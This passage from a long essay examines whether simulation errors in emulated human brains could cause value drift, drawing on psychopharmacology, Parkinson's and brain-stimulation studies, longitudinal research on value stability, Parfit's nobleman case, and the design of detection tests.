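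Other drugs seem to work through the emotions and beliefs that influence moral judgement. Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, gave 41 people a small dose of lorazepam, which reduces anxiety. Their approval of harm in personal dilemmas rose from 34 to 40 per cent, replicating an earlier finding. In a second sample, the drug had more effect on what people thought permissible for themselves than for others. A change in a general principle about harm should have shifted both equally. In *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people*, the dopamine blocker haloperidol made participants less likely to think that someone dividing money with them meant to harm them. An emulated person who became more suspicious than the original might therefore treat people worse while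 holding the same principles.

Most of these experiments measured the effects of one dose within a few hours. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* followed people who took a similar antidepressant or a placebo for 26 days on average. The drug made them less sensitive to reinforcement, the rewards and penalties people learn from. The researchers detected no effect in their other tests of thinking and emotion.

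### Years on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and many patients spend years taking drugs that act on the dopamine system. Some of these drugs, called dopamine agonists, stimulate dopamine receptors directly and can cause impulse-control disorders. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) lists pathological gambling, hypersexuality, impulsive shopping and binge-eating.

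In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7 per cent of 613 patients had such a disorder, compared with 1.6 per cent of people without Parkinson's. Dopamine agonists increased the risk, and higher doses increased it further. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) compared patients who took agonists with patients who did not, which helps to separate the drug's effects from those of the disease. They found impulse control problems in 15.4 per cent of the 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of the 217 others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

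Binck and colleagues also followed 156 patients for two years and found that impulse-control problems became more common among those on agonists. This is the closest human parallel to a constant chemical error whose effects take time to appear, but it is imperfect because the disease progresses and doctors adjust doses.

In 2011, a forum commenter imagined a glitch that made an emulated person give away all their money, and somewhat similar behaviour has been reported in patients taking a drug for Parkinson's disease. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* describes three patients who became excessively generous after starting the dopamine agonist pramipexole. Two of them gave to strangers and casual acquaintances as well as to people they knew. In all three, the generosity lessened or stopped when they reduced or gave up the drug.

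Their recovery suggests that the drug had overridden their commitments without erasing them. A patient who gambles away the family's savings may likewise still think it is wrong, in which case the drug has damaged the ability to act on a value. But recovery is not guaranteed. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often such behaviour goes away or persists. The cause could also be harder to find in an emulation, because a doctor who sees reckless gambling knows which drug to suspect, while the emulation's operators might have thousands of parameters to check.

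### The dispute over brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats some patients with Parkinson's disease by sending regular pulses of current through electrodes in the brain, often to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* assessed 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. After stimulation, they scored lower on persistence and on "self-transcendence", a scale on which low scores indicate self-centredness. Their relatives reported that they had become more likely to act without thinking. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, points out that these patients had rated their own impulsiveness as unchanged. If the relatives were right, the person whose judgement has changed may be the least able to notice it.

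Researchers disagree about how often stimulation changes personality. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists wrote about such changes far more often than primary studies found them. In a reply, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, clinicians stressed that Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also alter mood and personality, which makes it hard to tell which changes the electrodes caused. The study of 40 patients has this problem, because their dopamine doses fell over the same three months.

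It remains unclear whether deep brain stimulation changes personality. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) noted a lack of randomised trials in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, and *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* calls the existing results inconsistent. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) still considered the question unresolved in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. They asked 32 patients with electrodes or levodopa pumps, and their relatives, to recall any changes, so their results depend on how accurately everyone remembered what the patient used to be like. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* adds that researchers disagree about what personality is. A change in personality would also not necessarily be a change in moral commitments, since an impulsive person can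 be as honest as a cautious one.

### System-wide shifts and scattered errors

A drug reaches every cell that has the right receptors, and even a modest dose can change how people weigh another person's pain. Scattered changes in synapses appear to affect moral judgement much less. If human synapses change nearly as much as the mouse spines that Loewenstein and colleagues imaged, people keep broadly the same moral views despite this constant change.

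Averaging may explain part of the difference. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs, and each is wrong by a random 10 per cent. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by 10/√10,000, or 0.1 per cent. If instead all the inputs are too strong by 1 per cent, nothing cancels and the total is wrong by 1 per cent, ten times as much. Random rounding causes errors that mostly cancel, while a mistake in how neurons respond to serotonin would cause errors that add up.

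There is still little evidence that scattered errors are harmless. Nobody has tested whether removing random synapses from a person's brain changes how they judge promises. In Koenigs and colleagues' study, the 12 people with brain damage outside the vmPFC answered moral dilemmas much as healthy people did, but the researchers had chosen them because their injuries spared the regions thought to be important for emotion. Their answers show that substantial damage can leave responses to dilemmas intact, but not what scattered damage within the vmPFC would do.

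System-wide shifts are not always harmful, either. About 85 per cent of the agonist users in Luxembourg had no impulse-control problem. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reanalysed older data, then tested 208 more people on 24 moral scenarios, and found no effect in either case. Freitas and Osório (2022), in *Moral judgment and hormones*, reviewed 20 studies of cortisol, oxytocin and testosterone and found only a trend towards an association with moral judgement, which varied with the person and the situation.

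The vmPFC patients also show that a change confined to one region can alter moral judgement. A better generalisation is that moral judgement is most vulnerable when many cells with related functions change together because they share a chemical or a location. If so, a slightly wrong model of a neuromodulator would threaten an emulated person's values more than random rounding errors would. This is an inference from medical evidence, and no experiment has compared the two directly.

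It is also unclear how small an error could alter moral judgement. Crockett and colleagues found larger effects in lighter people, who received more citalopram for their weight, but they didn't test very small doses. If the effect were proportional, an error one-tenth as strong as the drug would raise the payment people required to shock a stranger from 44p to about 47p, a change nobody would notice in conversation.

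Such an error would affect the emulation from its first run, so its immediate effect would be a flaw in the copy, not value drift. It could cause drift later by changing what the emulation learns. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) links the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, discussed above, to this kind of learning, and the 26-day antidepressant study found that its drug blunted the response to reinforcement. If an emulated person got slightly less satisfaction than the original from helping people, they might help a little less often each year, lose the habit and eventually come to think it unimportant. Homeostatic plasticity might offset some of the error, but some people who take dopamine drugs develop impulse-control disorders despite similar feedback in their brains.

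The size of this effect is hard to predict, partly because the underlying science is unsettled. Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues began their meta-analysis, *Differential Associations of Dopamine and Serotonin With Reward and Punishment Processes*, because earlier studies had given conflicting accounts of how the two chemicals affect learning. People building an emulation would have to quantify these relationships while researchers still disagree about their direction.

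An emulation could also go wrong in ways that have no medical precedent. A software fault could reverse the effect of dopamine in only one region, or stop learning in the circuits for guilt while the rest of the brain kept learning normally. No patient has had either condition, so no doctor would know the early symptoms. An error such as a wrong constant would also last until somebody corrected it, whereas the body breaks down a dose of citalopram.

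## Telling value drift from an ordinary change of mind

If an emulated person takes promises less seriously after ten years, the cause may be an error in the simulation or the ordinary change that comes with age. The fourth premise of the worry is that errors produce a change that the person would not have undergone anyway and would not endorse. Testing this premise requires a baseline for how much people's values change without simulation error, and a criterion for which changes count as drift.

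### How much people change anyway

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important certain ideals are to them. Shalom Schwartz's scheme, the most widely used, includes benevolence, universalism (roughly, concern for everyone's welfare and for nature), security, power and hedonism. These values are broader than moral commitments, since someone can value benevolence highly and still break promises.

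Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. For each value, they ranked the participants by how much importance they gave it, then correlated the rankings from different surveys. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place, and 0 means that the earlier ranking did not predict the later one. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Over the twelve years, the correlation was 0.45 for benevolence, 0.47 for universalism and 0.38 for power, the least stable value.

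These numbers make people look more changeable than they probably are. If people's real values changed as much every year as the one-year figure suggests, the correlation after twelve years would be 0.53¹², or almost zero. Most of the apparent change must therefore come from imprecise questions and passing moods, which lower the correlation by about the same amount whether the surveys are one year apart or twelve. If that effect is constant and real change is steady, the Dutch figures imply that people's underlying values correlate at about 0.8 over twelve years. This rough calculation suggests that people's values do change, but slowly.

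Young adults change the most. Leijen and colleagues found that the correlation between each person's ranking of the values in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed surveys of 1,209 German peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. They found that all the values they measured kept changing up to age 40. With age, people cared more about others and about tradition and order, and less about success and power.

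Personality also becomes more stable with age. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 152 longitudinal studies, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio found that traits measured about seven years apart correlated at 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

*When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, a study of American-style college life, comes closer to moral commitments. It measured students' sense of moral obligation and their moral decisions in their first and final years. Scores four years apart correlated at 0.52 for obligations and 0.53 for decisions. The researchers used a statistical method that separates measurement error from real differences, so these figures suggest that the students really changed a good deal.

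Age seems to shift moral views only slightly in one direction. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* cites a meta-analysis of 492,298 people in which older people expressed slightly more moral concern, with an average correlation of 0.06. Age therefore accounted for less than half a per cent of the differences in moral concern between people.

The right baseline therefore depends on the person's age when scanned. Someone scanned at 20 should change considerably by 30, and an emulation that kept a 20-year-old's values intact for a decade would probably be inaccurate. Someone scanned at 60 should change less. No baseline exists for an emulation that has run for 200 years, and even studies lasting a decade are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two studies that take a true lifespan approach to adult values.

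### Changing one's answer within a fortnight

People also give different answers to the same moral question within days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 30 people, and then another 82, which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each group had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and a few cases were repeated in every session with the details rearranged. In the larger group, when almost everyone agreed on a case, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On controversial cases, people in the two groups departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Accidental selections do not fully explain these changes, because the larger group had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

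*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people, who each took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to facts such as a patient's number of children or past crimes. One group of 55 people often switched answers but gave the facts fairly similar weights from session to session. Their commitments seem to have been stable, and the switches seem to have come from noise in close cases. Another 153 people changed both their answers and their weights.

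Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on whichever fact they considered most important. They may have worked out what they really cared about, or they may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that only the first would be a legitimate change, and that a record of choices can't show which one happened.

Dilemmas about killing one person to save several give similar results. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8 to 20 per cent of people, depending on the dilemma, changed sides when they answered again. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as answers to such dilemmas. The changes in people's answers were not easy to explain as changes of mind based on reasons.

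A single changed answer is therefore almost no evidence of value drift if the question is hard, but it deserves attention if the question is easy. If an emulated person who has always condemned torture for fun starts to defend it, random variation in their answers is an unlikely explanation.

These studies also suggest that biological people don't change their values only in response to reasons. Forethought's list of things that change human values includes starvation and other physical conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Only new information and arguments are clearly grounds that a person would accept. Biological people can therefore undergo value drift too. Forethought expects emulations to inherit this tendency, so some drift in an emulation would be a sign of accuracy.

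### Four criteria

There are at least four ways to decide whether a change of values is drift.

- **Cause.** It is drift if it came from a fault, but not if it came from reasons and experience.
- **Counterfactual.** It is drift if the original, living the same life, would not have changed in the same way.
- **Earlier self.** It is drift if the person before the change would reject it.
- **Later self.** It is drift if the person after the change would reject it.

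They agree about simple cases and disagree about harder ones.

| Case | Cause | Counterfactual | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good argument persuades someone to stop eating meat | Not drift | Not drift | Not drift | Not drift |
| A young radical becomes a contented landlord with age | Unclear | Not drift | Drift | Not drift |
| A fault destroys sympathy that dementia would have destroyed anyway | Drift | Not drift | Drift | Unclear |
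| A fault makes someone cruel, and they are proud of it | Drift | Drift | Drift | Not drift |
| A fault makes someone kinder, and they are glad of it | Drift | Drift | Unclear | Not drift |

The first row assumes that the original would have heard the same argument and found it convincing, and that the meat-eater would have accepted it as a good reason.

Simulation errors and reasons can both contribute to a change of mind, so its cause may not show clearly whether it is drift. Suppose an error makes an emulated man slightly lonelier than the original would have been. He joins a religious community for the company, hears its arguments for pacifism and finds them convincing. He can defend his new view well, but without the error he would never have heard the arguments for it. A biological person might meet the same community because a train was late, and nobody would say that the delay had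 corrupted their values. The important question is whether the error only led him to the arguments or also made bad arguments seem good. In an emulation with small errors everywhere, both may be true to some extent.

Under the counterfactual criterion, a change counts as drift if the original would not have made it, so we don't have to separate reasons from faults. But tiny differences soon make two runs of the same brain diverge, so there is no single thing the original would have done, and we have to compare probabilities. Suppose we could run the original's next ten years 1,000 times with different noise, and it gave up a commitment in 100 of them. If the emulation gave it up in 300 of 1,000 runs, its errors would be responsible for about 200 of those 300 changes, assuming they never prevented one. For any particular run that changed, the odds would be two to one that the errors caused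 it, but nobody could say for certain.

This criterion also has an awkward consequence in the dementia case. If the original would have developed a disease that destroyed their sympathy for others, an emulation that lost its sympathy in the same way would pass, even though the person dreaded that decline. The counterfactual criterion measures whether the emulation is accurate, not whether the person has kept the values they want to keep. The fourth premise therefore also has to mention endorsement.

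### The young Russian nobleman

The best-known case of a conflict between earlier and later selves comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the older man asking her is only his corrupted successor.

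In middle age he does ask her. If she refuses, she overrules the man in front of her for the sake of the young man, who by his own account no longer exists. If she agrees, she breaks a promise that only the young man could have released her from.

The young man's view has some force because he has foreseen exactly how he might change. Wealth and comfort could make his ideals inconvenient, and he doesn't regard comfort as a reason to abandon the peasants. But he has also ruled out changes he ought to welcome. He might discover that peasants on neighbouring estates who were given land lost it to moneylenders within a year. If he then wanted to keep the estate in trust for them, his wife would still be bound to refuse, because his earlier self's veto covers every change of mind, including those that come from learning something new.

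The baseline data make such a veto look even less attractive. Millennials in the Dutch study reordered their values more than any other generation, and a rule that treated every change unwelcome to a 20-year-old as drift would classify much of ordinary adult change as a malfunction. It is better to ask whether the earlier self would accept the *grounds* for the change. The young nobleman could accept evidence about moneylenders as grounds for changing his mind but reject a fondness for good wine. This is why the definition of value drift used here refers to reasons and experiences the person would accept.

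That version has its own difficulty, because people are poor judges of what will persuade them. Someone who has never had children may insist that having them could not change their view of what parents owe. After a year with a baby, they may think they hadn't understood. Their earlier self would have rejected the grounds for the new view out of ignorance.

The later self knows more than the earlier one, but judges the change using the values that the change produced. Someone made cruel by a simulation fault may find their old scruples embarrassing, so their approval proves very little and we need other evidence. Their disapproval is much better evidence and makes a strong case for repair, because it shows that part of them still holds the old value, as with a patient who hates the gambling that a dopamine drug has caused.

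### A fault that makes someone kinder

Suppose the software emulating an accountant models serotonin with a slightly wrong constant, and harm to other people gradually comes to matter more to her. Over five years she stops mocking her colleagues, starts visiting a lonely neighbour and gives away a tenth of her income. Then the engineers find the error and offer to correct it. She refuses, because she likes who she has become and thinks she was rather unpleasant before.

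A fault caused the change, and we can suppose that the original accountant would have gone on mocking people. It is harder to know what she would have thought of the change before the scan. She may have wished she were kinder, in which case she would probably have been pleased with the result. But she might have wanted to become kinder by paying more attention to people, not through a mistake in a table of constants.

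This is value drift by the definition used here if the wrong constant caused the change, because a constant is neither a reason nor an experience. But some of her kindness may since have gained support from reasons or experiences. Her neighbour's gratitude is an experience, and she might accept it as grounds for visiting again. One test would be to correct the constant in a copy of her and see whether the copy still visits the neighbour. If the visits stopped within a week, the constant had been sustaining them. If they continued, she might have found her own reasons or only kept the habit.

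Even when a change seems to be for the better, the person's gladness may not be enough to justify leaving the error uncorrected. Suppose an error had the opposite effect on another emulated accountant and made him less caring. He has stopped lending money to his brother and no longer worries about his staff. He is also glad of the change, and says that people used to walk all over him. Anyone who would leave her error alone because she is glad would have to leave his alone too.

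Kindness may be better than hardness, which would be a reason to approve of her values, but they could still have drifted. Engineers who corrected his error and left hers would be choosing their customers' values for them. This is a different service from preserving a person, even though the engineers would mean well and some customers might pay for it.

The accountant's kindness may also grow past the level she would now choose, because the wrong constant is still there. In another ten years she might be unable to refuse any request, and give away her savings to whoever asked. She might approve each year of the small change since the year before, even though her first-year self would be horrified by the total. For slow drift, this is the main weakness of relying on the later self's judgment.

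The accountant's case weakens the worry in one respect. The fourth premise requires a change that the person would not endorse, and not all drift will be like that. So even if emulation errors would change people's values, it doesn't follow that the errors would do harm.

### Three signs of drift

Forethought considers an institution that stores its goals in one or more minds, which could be AI systems or emulated people, and consults them on difficult cases. Because these minds have to learn about a changing world, the institution has to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts. Forethought gives three practical grounds for suspecting drift.

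One sign of value drift is that the later version contradicts a value the original stated so plainly that any sensible listener would recognise the contradiction. The nobleman's document is an example of such a statement. This sign is easy to check, but it covers only values that someone wrote down, and people rarely write down everyday commitments such as not mocking their colleagues. It can also raise a false alarm. A man who once wrote that he would never lie, and who later lies to protect a refugee, has contradicted his statement but may still care about the same things.

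*Rejection by a less-informed version.* An earlier version of the person hears a limited but faithful summary of what the later one wants, or of how they reached that view, and is confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. This is fairer to the later self than a simple veto, because the summary can include the evidence about moneylenders. It also requires more than surprise or dislike. The difficulty, which Forethought acknowledges, is that a complex situation can be summarised in many ways, which could lead to different judgements. "I have stopped giving to my church" and "I have stopped giving to my church because the treasurer was stealing" are both true, but they would get different reactions.

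*Dependence on the order of the arguments.* Several copies of the same person reach different conclusions because they heard the same arguments in different orders, or because of something else that they themselves consider irrelevant. If the accountant supports a policy when she hears the case for it first and opposes it when she hears the case against it first, something other than the arguments determined her view.

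The experiments on repeated judgements show that this last sign is easy to misread. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a controversial question 86 per cent of the time, which is typical of the hard cases in the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. Two perfect copies, answering independently, would disagree about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), even if they heard the arguments in the same order. The institution would therefore have to show that copies disagree more often when they hear the arguments in different orders. Even that would show only that the person is easily swayed, and the original may have been just as easily swayed.

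None of the three signs would necessarily reveal the change in the kinder accountant. She hasn't contradicted any written principle, her earlier self may think it permissible to visit a neighbour, and the order of arguments makes no difference to her. The signs are most useful for detecting broken rules and unstable reasoning, but a person may gradually change how much weight she gives to other people's interests without breaking a rule or reasoning unstably.

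### Whether changed morals make a changed person

The young nobleman thought that losing his ideals would mean ceasing to exist. Many people seem to feel something similar. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about a man called Jim who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. In different versions, Jim recovers fully, or loses the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim recovered fully, 2.7 when he lost object recognition, 3.7 when he lost his memories, 3.7 when he lost his desires and 4.8 when he lost his conscience.

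In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that would permanently remove a single trait, and rated from 0 to 100 per cent how much each pill would change a person. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, other personality traits 52 and memories 39. Removing a vice counted about as much as removing a virtue. A pill that stopped someone "being a jerk" scored 64 per cent, the same as one that took away their empathy. By this standard, the kinder accountant has changed as much as a person who has become callous. Feldman and Wong successfully repeated the research in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications.

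Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then turned from imaginary cases to real ones, surveying 248 people who were close to someone with a degenerative brain disease, mostly as husbands or wives. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated whether the patient was still the same person underneath on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so severity alone did not explain the difference.

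The researchers then estimated how strongly each symptom predicted perceived identity change, holding the others constant. A rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. For language problems, the figure was 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect. Perceived identity change also accounted statistically for the damage the diseases did to the relationship between patient and carer.

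This evidence has several weaknesses. The same person reported both the moral change and the sense of lost identity, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband may have remembered him as kinder than he was. The participants were volunteers from online support groups, and about a fifth of those who started the survey did not finish it. In the experiment about Jim, even the complete loss of conscience produced an average rating only slightly past the neutral point of 4, and a drifting emulation would probably lose far less of its conscience.

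A deeper objection is that people who deny that the patient is "still Jim" may mean only that he is very unlike his old self. People say "he's not the man I married" without thinking the marriage is void. *The moral self and moral duties* addresses this by asking what duties people would have towards a patient who has changed. It concludes that similarity alone can't explain the earlier findings and that the answers partly reflect beliefs about identity, though the experiment couldn't completely separate the two.

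Even if the findings are about identity, they describe what people believe, and people could be wrong. The Dutch and German surveys also count against a strict version of the belief, because values change considerably between 20 and 40 and hardly anyone concludes that the 20-year-old has died. If moral change ends a person's existence at all, the change must be very large or happen in the wrong way.

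The nobleman's argument becomes weaker if we take it literally. If losing his ideals would end his existence, the estate will belong to somebody else by the time the document takes effect. The young man has a right to give the land away only if he and the older man are the same person. An emulated person who demanded in advance that engineers undo any later change of values would face the same problem. The more their later self differs from them, the less obvious it is that they have a right to decide what happens to it.

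Friends and relatives may not be impartial judges of such changes either. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments in which people thought of another person's "true self" as morally good. Someone who believes this may think the kinder accountant has finally become herself and the harder one has lost himself, although the same constant was wrong in both. People who disagree about what is good could then disagree about which of the two has drifted.

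## How drift could be detected

An emulated person's friends see only part of their life and may disagree about which changes are for the worse, so whoever runs the emulation would need measurements and something to compare them with. Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests, mainly to help builders decide how much detail to include. The tests could also be a starting point for detecting value drift.

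### A battery of tests

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the real person. A faithful emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia, even if that lowers its test scores.

Some tests measure the simulated network. Builders can check how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly the spikes of different neurons are correlated, whether patterns recur, and how the network responds to a stimulus. No single measure is enough to compare two such complicated systems, so each would contribute to an overall score. Researchers can learn little about a person's character from these tests because they cannot yet read the meaning of most spikes, and an emulation that broke its promises might still have normal firing statistics.

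The other tests measure behaviour. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one shown, say, three steps earlier. In the Stroop test, the word "red" might appear in green ink, and the person has to name the colour of the ink. Further tests cover planning, dexterity, solving mazes and retelling stories. Linssen and Koene would also check private memories and skill in the person's profession, and suggest questionnaires about mystical experiences.

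Linssen and Koene hardly discuss moral commitments. They come closest when they briefly mention tests for social cognition, for understanding what other people think, and for prosocial behaviour. An emulation could become a habitual liar and still do well on tests of memory, language and planning. Operators would have to add a set of moral tests, which might include sacrificial dilemmas, choices between money and a stranger's pain, and situations in which the person could profit from a lie.

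Any such battery has to be reliable and valid. A test is reliable if its results stay consistent regardless of who gives it and when. One check is to split the test in two and compare a person's scores on each half. Designers can also include questions that detect exaggeration, careless answers and attempts to look good. A test is valid if it measures what its designers intended, so its results should predict real-world behaviour and agree with other tests of the same trait.

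A moral test is harder to make valid than reliable. A person who has stopped caring about honesty still knows how an honest person would answer a questionnaire, and has a motive to answer that way if a bad result would have consequences for them. Their scores could be consistent from year to year and still be wrong.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing an emulation's fidelity. No standard battery exists, and nobody knows which tests overlap, which are missing or what score would be good enough.

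Linssen and Koene also warn that leaving a biological body behind may well change a person's needs, desires and goals, even if the emulation is perfect. They therefore suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before the person has had time to rethink their life.

Those first results could also serve as a baseline. A difference between the original's records and the emulation's first results would point to a copying error or an immediate effect of uploading, while a difference between the first and later results would point to later change. The emulation's responses may be atypical on its first day without a body, so operators would probably want several baseline sessions. They would also have to repeat the tests for years, because slow drift would not show up in the first week.

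### What to compare an emulation with

Suppose an emulated judge has passed harsher sentences every year for a decade. He may have changed his mind, but his emulation also contains three errors, any of which could be responsible. The computer rounds off small changes to his synapses, the builders left out a hormone, and they gave his brain a typical rate of clearing dopamine instead of his own. Finding each error takes a different comparison.

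Running copies of him at different levels of precision would expose the rounding error. If copies with finer rounding or shorter time steps became less harsh, numerical error would be at least part of the cause. Linssen and Koene point out that such versions are easy to run. But all of them would lack the hormone and would clear dopamine at the wrong rate, so even perfect agreement between them would not be evidence against either mistake.

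To find the missing hormone, the operators would need a reference run with more biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until noticeable effects appear. The operators can then leave out of later emulations the details that make no difference.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model that tracks chemical concentrations as well as the brain's electrical activity needs 1,000 times as much computing power as one that tracks only the electrical activity. The computation needed to simulate ten years of the judge's life with the simpler model would cover less than four days with the detailed one. The detailed model would also have more parameters that its builders could get wrong, so if the two models gave different results, the detailed one would not necessarily be right.

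Neither comparison would reveal the wrong dopamine rate, because every run would share it. The correct rate existed only in the judge's brain, which the usual scan destroyed. The operators could still look for signs of the error in recordings of his brain, psychological tests, old judgments and letters. These could show that he used to be more lenient, but not whether he would have become harsher anyway. They also become less useful with time, because a record from the year before the scan is a good guide to what he should be like a year after it, but a poor one after 40 years.

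### An experiment with 800 copies

The precision comparison is the easiest to turn into an experiment. The operators make two groups of copies of the same person, identical except that one group runs at lower precision. After some years, they give every copy the same set of moral tests and compare the two groups' average scores.

A single pair of copies would not be enough, because even identical copies diverge. Let d be the difference between the averages, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. The number of copies needed in each group is about

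n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 16/d².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when precision makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation requires 64 copies per group. A shift of 0.2 requires 400 per group, and a shift of 0.1 requires 1,600.

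Running the copies for longer would reduce the number needed, because bias builds up faster than noise. In the earlier illustration of a slow variable without feedback, the bias is 0.01 a year and the noise is 0.1 per square root of a year. If only the low-precision group has the bias, d is 0.1√t after t years, so each group needs 1,600/t copies. The operators could run 1,600 copies per group for one year, 400 for four years or 160 for ten, but the total is always 1,600 years of emulated life per group. When the illustration's feedback is included, the shift eventually stops growing, and each group needs at least 80 copies however long the operators wait.

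These figures assume a single overall score. If the battery had 20 separate scales, an average of one would give a false alarm even if precision had no effect. Making the threshold 20 times stricter for each scale would solve this but raise the number of copies per group needed to detect a shift of 0.2 from 400 to about 750.

Rare changes would be even harder to detect. Suppose 1 per cent of the high-precision copies lost a commitment completely, compared with 2 per cent of the low-precision copies. The average scores would barely differ. The operators would need about 2,300 copies per group to detect the difference by counting losses.

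This experiment raises an ethical problem because every copy may be a person. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement about the moral status of an upload or which mental capacities would give it one. If the copies are conscious, 800 people would each spend four years in the experiment, half of them running at a precision the experimenters suspect is harmful. Linssen and Koene think that low-fidelity emulation could make people prone to mental disorders, including ones not found in nature. They want clear rules about who is liable if years of such emulation damage somebody.

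The original could consent before the scan, and each copy would remember having consented. But four years later the 800 copies would have lived different lives, and some would want to leave. Letting them leave would be right, but it could bias the results. Copies whose commitment to keeping promises had weakened would probably be the most likely to break their promise to stay, so drift would look rarer than it was if the experimenters studied only the copies that stayed. The experimenters would also have to decide in advance what happens to the copies at the end, since shutting them down might amount to killing them.

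A less troubling method would be to study people who are already running as emulations. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell different levels of fidelity at different prices, so researchers could compare customers on cheap and expensive plans without creating anyone for the purpose. However, the groups would also differ in wealth, and losing money or status can change people's values too. Assigning customers to plans at random would remove that problem, but few people would agree to have the accuracy of their own emulation chosen at random.

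### The person's own consistency as the standard

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so even a perfect copy would not match all of the original's earlier answers. Researchers who simulate people with language models already allow for this when they score their simulations. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, answered surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers and had it predict their answers to other questions. These simulations are not emulations, but the same scoring method would work for both.

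When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 per cent of their earlier answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The simulations matched 72.8 per cent of the original answers, or about 92 per cent of the participants' own rate. Choosing the most common answer for everybody would have matched 59.3 per cent, so the simulations were about two thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency. A second model, which the researchers had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, matched 75.2 per cent.

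The game results are more discouraging for a moral battery. Players decided, for example, how much money to share and whether to trust somebody. Between the two sessions, people's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations' choices were off by 0.29, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everybody. Simulations given interviews and surveys as well as basic facts such as age and politics did no better than those given the basic facts alone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A moral battery for emulations should therefore include choices in which the person stands to lose something.

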